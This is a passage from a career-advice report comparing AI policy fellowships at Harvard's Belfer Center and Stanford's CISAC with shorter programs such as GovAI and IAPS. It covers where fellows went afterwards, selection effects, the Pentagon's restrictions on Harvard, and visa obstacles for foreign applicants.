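None of the six traced AI fellows entered government service. An older list published by CISAC gives the next steps of 17 of its 2018–19 fellows, whatever their subject. Fourteen were going to universities, research institutes or further fellowships, including two who stayed at CISAC. Two were going to companies, one of them to do policy research at Facebook. Only Timothy Mungie was entering government service, in a new military assignment.

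One of the 23 fellows moved directly into government, and that person's assignment was in the armed forces. The list is better evidence than a few famous careers because CISAC drew it up before anyone knew who would become prominent. But it records only each fellow's first job after the fellowship, and some may have entered government later, as Buchanan did.

Michael Horowitz could be another indirect case. He was deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities, according to the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*. Whether he held a Belfer fellowship is unconfirmed, so none of these counts include him.

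### From government, think tanks and the armed forces

People move from government into fellowships much more often than the reverse. Of the 25 senior fellows the Belfer Center named in its announcements for 2024–25 and 2025–26, at least 19 had held government, diplomatic or military posts, judging by their biographies. Most of the former officials on Belfer's website held high office before their fellowships, though an applicant could easily conclude that the fellowships led to it.

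Carme Artigas is the clearest example in AI. She had been Spain's secretary of state for digitalization and AI and was co-chair of the UN's AI advisory body when the Belfer Center (2024) named her a senior fellow. A year later, the center's program on defense and emerging technology took on Kathleen Hicks, a former US deputy secretary of defense, and Aditi Kumar, who had helped run the Pentagon unit that buys commercial technology for the military.

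Daniel Poneman was one of the center's first research fellows, later became deputy secretary of energy, and returned to the center as a senior fellow in 2024. His career was in nuclear and energy policy, so it can't be used to predict what happens to AI fellows, but it shows that many years can pass between a fellowship and a senior government post.

Some people come to a fellowship in the middle of a government career. Karen Miller, a nuclear engineer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, worked at the State Department from 2019 to 2021 on loan from the laboratory. She then became a visiting scholar at CISAC, where she planned to study how countries could cooperate to reduce the risks of military competition in AI, space and cyberspace. An official with a permanent job can use a year like this to learn a new subject without having to look for work at the end.

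Think-tank researchers also come for a research year. Elsa Kania is a postdoctoral fellow at CISAC in 2026–27 and an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS, a Washington think tank. She has a doctorate from Harvard and studies China's military strategy, defense innovation and emerging technology, according to CISAC. She was already part of the Washington policy world before the fellowship, so a later think-tank job would be a return to it.

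Military officers normally return to their service. In 2025–26, the Army War College sent Mike Cooke, who studied the ethics of AI and automated systems in combat. The Air Force sent Peter Lind, a fighter pilot with a doctorate in international relations, whose interests include AI. This year's visitors include Deborah Gaddis, a tanker pilot who has written on AI-based predictive policing, and Ray Ragan, an Army reservist who holds patents in applied AI. These officers may well take what they learn about AI back to the armed forces, but they already had government careers.

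### Between the two centers

At least seven of CISAC's fellows from 2019–20 to 2025–26 had previously been fellows at Belfer. Six of them, including Sanne Verschuren and Patrick Hulme, had been in Belfer's International Security Program. Verschuren studied why states choose particular weapons, and Hulme studied Congress's role in decisions to use force. None of the seven had AI as a research topic at CISAC.

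Reid Pauly was a research assistant at CISAC before graduate school, then a predoctoral fellow at Belfer while at MIT, and later returned to CISAC as a postdoc. According to the Stanton Foundation, Cunningham was a predoctoral fellow in the same Belfer cybersecurity project as Buchanan and then also went to CISAC.

Fellows also move from CISAC to Belfer. Two of the 17 people on CISAC's 2019 list were leaving for postdocs at Belfer, and George did the same after finishing her doctorate. She is the only one of the six traced AI fellows who held fellowships at both centers, and the second was another temporary post before CSET.

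## How much does the fellowship itself help, and when is another route better?

A fellowship probably helps most by paying for time to write. Contact with former officials and practice in policy writing may help too. The value of the institution's name is harder to judge, because fellows already have good prospects when they are selected. No published study appears to measure any of these effects at Belfer or CISAC.

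### Four ways a fellowship could help

Fellows are paid for nine to eleven months, and even CISAC's long list of duties leaves most of the week for research. The benefit of this time is plausible because books and articles take months of work and university hiring committees give them great weight. But it is unproven without a comparison between what fellows publish over the next few years and what similar people publish after a year of teaching. Ding published a book in 2024 on the subject he had studied at CISAC, but it was also the subject of his dissertation, so the fellowship may only have sped it up.

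Neither center has published a test of whether its fellows get better at writing for policymakers. Such a test would be easy to run, since officials could grade memos that fellows wrote in September and in June without knowing which were which. CISAC requires fellows to practice this kind of writing, while at Belfer it depends on the fellow. The practice should help most with employers that test applicants. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) gives candidates for its Washington fellowship a paid work test, according to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*. A candidate who can write a clear memo does well on that test, whether or not their CV includes Harvard.

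Both centers offer contact with former officials. According to the Belfer Center, Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, a former White House homeland security adviser, leads a biosecurity initiative in the program that hosts the Technology and Geopolitics fellows. Belfer also reports that its faculty and fellows advised current and former senior officials in 2025, but this doesn't show how often junior fellows took part. Asking former fellows who told them about their next job and who recommended them would provide better evidence.

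Researchers could measure how much the fellowship's name helps by sending employers pairs of CVs that differ only in the fellowship, adapting a method economists use to study hiring discrimination. Nobody seems to have tried this with Belfer or CISAC. The name should matter most to someone whose university is little known in Washington. Elsa Kania needed it less because she came to CISAC with a Harvard doctorate and a CNAS affiliation.

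### The selection effect

A selection effect is a difference in outcomes because the people chosen were already likely to succeed. Buchanan had been a Marshall Scholar and had a doctorate from King's College London when he came to Belfer. Ding had been a Rhodes Scholar and worked at GovAI and CSET before he started at CISAC. Both might well have had similar careers without a fellowship.

According to the Stanton Foundation, Patrick Hulme held a fellowship at Notre Dame and spent a summer at RAND, a large policy research organization, before he went to Belfer and then to CISAC. Each post made the next one easier to get, so it is hard to credit any one of them with where he ended up.

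The fairest comparison would be between fellows and the finalists the same center rejected, since both groups wanted the fellowship and reached the final round. The center presumably picked the stronger finalists, so a study should concentrate on people with nearly equal scores. Some rejected finalists would have gone to another good fellowship, but including them is useful because applicants want to know how much better Belfer is than their next best option.

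Neither center has enough AI fellows to measure the fellowship's effect by comparing them with rejected finalists. If a fellowship raised the share of finalists working in government within five years from 20% to 30%, a study would need about 290 fellows and 290 rejected finalists to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At eight new fellows a year, CISAC would need about 36 years to reach 290. Counting only AI fellows, at the rate of 12 in seven years, it would take about 170 years.

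Researchers can get around this by pooling programs. *Getting your foot in the door* (2025), from The People Lab at the Harvard Kennedy School, pooled four American public-sector fellowships, including the Presidential Management Fellows Program, and compared fellows with finalists who did not take part. It covered 2,141 people from 17 cohorts, followed for up to 19 years. Those programs prepare people for public service, so their effects may differ from those of a research year at a university. But Belfer, CISAC and similar centers could copy the design if they kept records of their finalists and shared them.

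The evidence on more similar programs is weaker. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run policy fellowships for scientists and engineers since 1973 and has about 4,000 alumni. AAAS reports that 88% gained lasting professional connections and 76% continued to advocate for specific policies. It gives no figures for rejected applicants, many of whom probably made lasting connections in other jobs.

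According to the Stanton Foundation's *International and Nuclear Security*, the foundation pays young scholars to spend twelve months working on nuclear security at one of seven institutions, including Belfer and CISAC. The program would be a good one to evaluate because the same funder supports similar people at different hosts, but no evaluation appears to be public.

### Shorter fellowships and direct jobs

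The table compares two short AI policy fellowships with a year-long nuclear policy fellowship that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, offered in 2025 with Stanton funding. The Carnegie fellowship would suit an AI researcher only if their project concerned nuclear weapons.

| | GovAI, Washington | IAPS AI Policy Fellowship | Carnegie nuclear policy post |
|---|---|---|---|
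| Length | 3 months | 3 months, with possible extension | About 12 months |
| Pay | $21,000 and help with travel | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows; $3,000 more in Washington or London | $66,000 to $137,000 |
| Degree | None required | None required | Doctorate, final year of one, or law degree |
| Right to work | Must already have it in the US | Must already have it for the Washington track; remote work possible from many countries | Carnegie sponsors visas |

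GovAI pays $7,000 a month. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, pays $6,000 to $8,000 before the supplement. A postdoc in Belfer's International Security Program gets about $6,500, so the short fellowships pay about as well while they last. Their drawback is that they last only three months, although more than half of IAPS's last cohort extended by 4 to 12 weeks, according to its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*.

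IAPS expects to take up to 45 people in one round, about five times as many as CISAC takes in a year. Its former fellows have found jobs at RAND, the Future of Life Institute, the Institute for Progress and IAPS itself. GovAI reports that its alumni have gone on to government, think tanks, AI companies and universities. Neither organization publishes the share of its fellows who got such jobs, and the selection effect applies to both as much as to Harvard.

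The short fellowships also cover questions that the centers' AI posts leave out. Mauricio Baker of RAND, an IAPS mentor in 2026, works on how countries could check that others are keeping to an agreement on AI. A researcher with that interest would fit better at IAPS than in CISAC's Geopolitics of AI post.

Some people can do a GovAI or IAPS fellowship first and then one at Belfer or CISAC. GovAI's 2027 fellowship ends on April 9 and the IAPS program on May 14, and a Belfer or CISAC year begins in the autumn. Applications for the GovAI and IAPS programs have closed, so anyone starting now will have to wait for the next round.

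The Horizon Fellowship is longer and closer to government. It has placed people with expertise in AI and other new technologies in congressional offices, federal agencies and Washington think tanks for up to two years. The work authorization a fellow needs depends on the placement, and applicants can check the pay in the current call for applications. GovAI has also offered a Research Scholar post, which usually lasts a year and so is closer in length to a Belfer or CISAC fellowship.

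The career advice organization 80,000 Hours recommends looking into Horizon, TechCongress, the AAAS fellowships and a few others. Its *AI policy and strategy research* lists GovAI, IAPS, CSET and RAND among the top organizations, but not Belfer or CISAC. Their absence is weak evidence against them, since the list isn't meant to be complete and concentrates on groups that specialize in AI or its largest risks. Coefficient Giving, the main funder of 80,000 Hours, has also funded several of the organizations listed. Still, the omission suggests that people in AI governance don't treat a Belfer or CISAC fellowship as a standard first step.

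Someone who wants to work on policy and can get a think-tank job is usually better off taking it than any fellowship. The job gives them colleagues in Washington and regular practice in policy writing, and it usually has no fixed end date. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* describes junior think-tank jobs as particularly good preparation for Congress or the executive branch. It advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because promotion to a senior post usually takes a long time.

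### A year away from Washington

Policy jobs often depend on personal contacts. According to 80,000 Hours, someone trying to enter a new part of Washington may have 20 to 30 informal conversations before finding the right role. Those conversations are harder to arrange from Cambridge and much harder from California.

The election calendar adds to the fellowship's drawbacks. The new Congress takes office in January 2027, eight months before the next fellows arrive, so someone ready to work there should look for a job now. A Technology and Geopolitics fellow who finishes on June 30, 2028 will be looking for work four months before a presidential election. Few political appointments will be open to them until the new term begins, nearly seven months after they finish.

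A doctoral student with two chapters left to write gives up less by taking a year for a fellowship, because they couldn't start a full-time job in Washington anyway. Federal layoffs also reduce what the student loses by waiting, because new PhDs now have to compete for policy work with people who have long federal experience. In The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Kennedy School American Service Fellows Praise Opportunity Amid Federal Layoffs* (2026), members of a new Kennedy School program called it a critical landing pad for public servants. One of them, David Gleaton, had spent more than 20 years in federal technology jobs.

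The American Service Fellowship comes with a $100,000 scholarship for a one-year master's degree. For an official without a doctorate, it may be a more realistic way into the Kennedy School than a Belfer research fellowship.

### Research that AI may overtake

A peer-reviewed article can take more than a year to appear. If it measures what a particular AI model can do, readers will probably be using better models by then. AI can also draft background papers and literature reviews quickly, so a fellow who spends the year on those will have little to show employers.

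Work on how institutions behave lasts longer. Ding's research on past industrial revolutions, for example, doesn't go out of date when a new model is released. Early work can also become useful later. According to 80,000 Hours, CSET researchers began studying export controls and other AI policy questions in 2019, when few policymakers were interested, and later testified to Congress about controls on hardware.

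A fellow can reduce the risk by publishing a short policy paper early in the year and later turning it into an article, which fits CISAC's requirements. But several experts have warned 80,000 Hours that much AI governance research may turn out to be useless, and a fellowship at a famous university doesn't remove that risk.

### Harvard's conflict with the federal government

The Pentagon is ending all graduate-level military fellowships and certificate programs at Harvard from the 2026–27 academic year, although people already enrolled can finish, according to *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman, Sean Parnell*. The decision directly affects Belfer's 42-year-old National Security Fellowship for senior officers and intelligence professionals, according to Harvard Gazette (2026).

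Pentagon staff can still attend Harvard in their own time and at their own expense, according to *Why the Pentagon Is Cutting Off Harvard and What That Means* (2026). But active-duty officers need permission from their superiors even if Harvard pays, according to *Harvard Kennedy School Prepares Contingency Plans After Pentagon Restricts Military Participation* (2026). The Pentagon's restrictions don't cover civilian predocs or postdocs who don't work there.

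Moving to Washington wouldn't avoid the problem. The Department of War's *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026) lists 93 canceled fellowships for senior officers at 22 institutions. Harvard lost the most, with 21, but Georgetown lost six, CSIS four, and CNAS and Brookings two each. Carnegie Mellon lost five, even though it hosts the Army's AI integration center (Ma, 2026, *Pentagon chief blocks officers from attending Ivy League schools*).

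Stanford has so far avoided this cut. Lawfare reported that it was on a preliminary Army list of institutions at "moderate to high risk" of losing military education funding, but it isn't among the 22. CISAC has four visiting lieutenant colonels this year, which is consistent with that. The Pentagon has also ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign ties and report the results by August 31, 2026, to stay eligible for federal research money. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon probes 30 U.S. academic institutions for potential ties to adversaries* lists Harvard but not Stanford.

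Stanford's position could still change. In November 2025 the State Department reportedly proposed suspending Stanford and Harvard from a research partnership over diversity policies (Fox News, *How universities are putting ‘lipstick on a pig’ by hiding DEI programs*). Yet *‘Academic, not partisan’* (Alderson, 2026) reported that Stanford faculty had worked with the same department on a curriculum for a new manufacturing school. Even universities the Pentagon favors can face scrutiny. It chose the University of North Carolina and Virginia Tech to train senior officers (The College Fix, *Department of War taps Virginia Tech, UNC Chapel Hill*, 2026), but both are on its list for the foreign-ties audit.

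Harvard is doing better in court, where last year it won cases over more than $2 billion in research funding and over its right to enroll international students. The government appealed both, and judges heard arguments in October (Moody, 2026, *3 Takeaways From the Harvard v. Trump Appeal Hearings*). In November another judge dismissed the government's suit for Harvard's admissions records, but the government can refile it (Rahman, 2026, *Trump suffers another legal setback in escalating Harvard battle*). Foreign applicants to Belfer should ask Harvard how a loss in the enrollment case would affect visiting scholars on J-1 visas.

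All of this concerns universities and doesn't show that agencies reject individual applicants with Harvard on their CVs. Pete Hegseth, the secretary who signed the order, studied at the Kennedy School. A fellow's references may matter more. Colin Kahl, who served in President Biden's Pentagon, supervises both of CISAC's AI posts with named supervisors, and 80,000 Hours warns that association with one party can shut people out of many political jobs under the other. Meghan O'Sullivan, Belfer's director, worked in George W. Bush's White House. Someone who hopes to work for either party should look for mentors from both. GovAI stresses that its Washington program is bipartisan, and its network includes people with experience at the conservative Heritage Foundation.

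### Three applicants

A political scientist finishing a doctorate on AI and deterrence should apply to both centers and for jobs in the same autumn. If they want to become a professor and need another article, the fellowship is the better choice. If they want to work in Washington and a think tank offers them a permanent job on AI, they should take it, because after a fellowship they might just be looking for the same jobs a year later. Without such an offer, they should take the fellowship, preferably at CISAC, where they would practice policy writing.

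A machine-learning engineer without a doctorate would do better to look at IAPS, GovAI, Horizon and TechCongress than to spend five years on a doctorate just to qualify for Belfer or CISAC. Severin Field, for example, had a master's degree in computer science and had worked on AI software at Intel before joining IAPS, where he contributed to a report on democratic oversight of AI. An engineer could ask for three months of leave, write something public and see whether the work suits them. Engineers who want to stay technical could also apply to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models for national security risks, if they meet its citizenship rules. Nova becomes an option once they are senior in a company.

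Non-citizens who want government work have the hardest choice, because most federal jobs require US citizenship and no fellowship can change that. GovAI's Washington program accepts only people who can already work in the United States. The university centers have an advantage here because they accept any nationality and can bring fellows in on a J-1 visa, though citizens of countries under the US travel ban may still be unable to come.

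Staying in the US after the fellowship is difficult for foreign fellows. The government has introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B workers entering the country, and a federal court upheld it in December 2025, according to George Washington University's *GW Weekly Federal Update (January 15)* (2026). Few think tanks would pay that for a junior researcher. In October 2026, Inside Higher Ed reported that the administration expected institutions to pay a $70,000 fee for Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign graduates work on a student visa. Anyone relying on either route should ask the employer whether the fee applies and who would pay it.

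For most people in this position, their own government is a better target. GovAI's network includes people who have worked at the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office. A British or European researcher could spend a year at Belfer or CISAC and then apply to those bodies, or do the IAPS fellowship remotely and apply a few months later. The year-long fellowship makes more sense if they also need time to finish a dissertation or want to study American policy firsthand.
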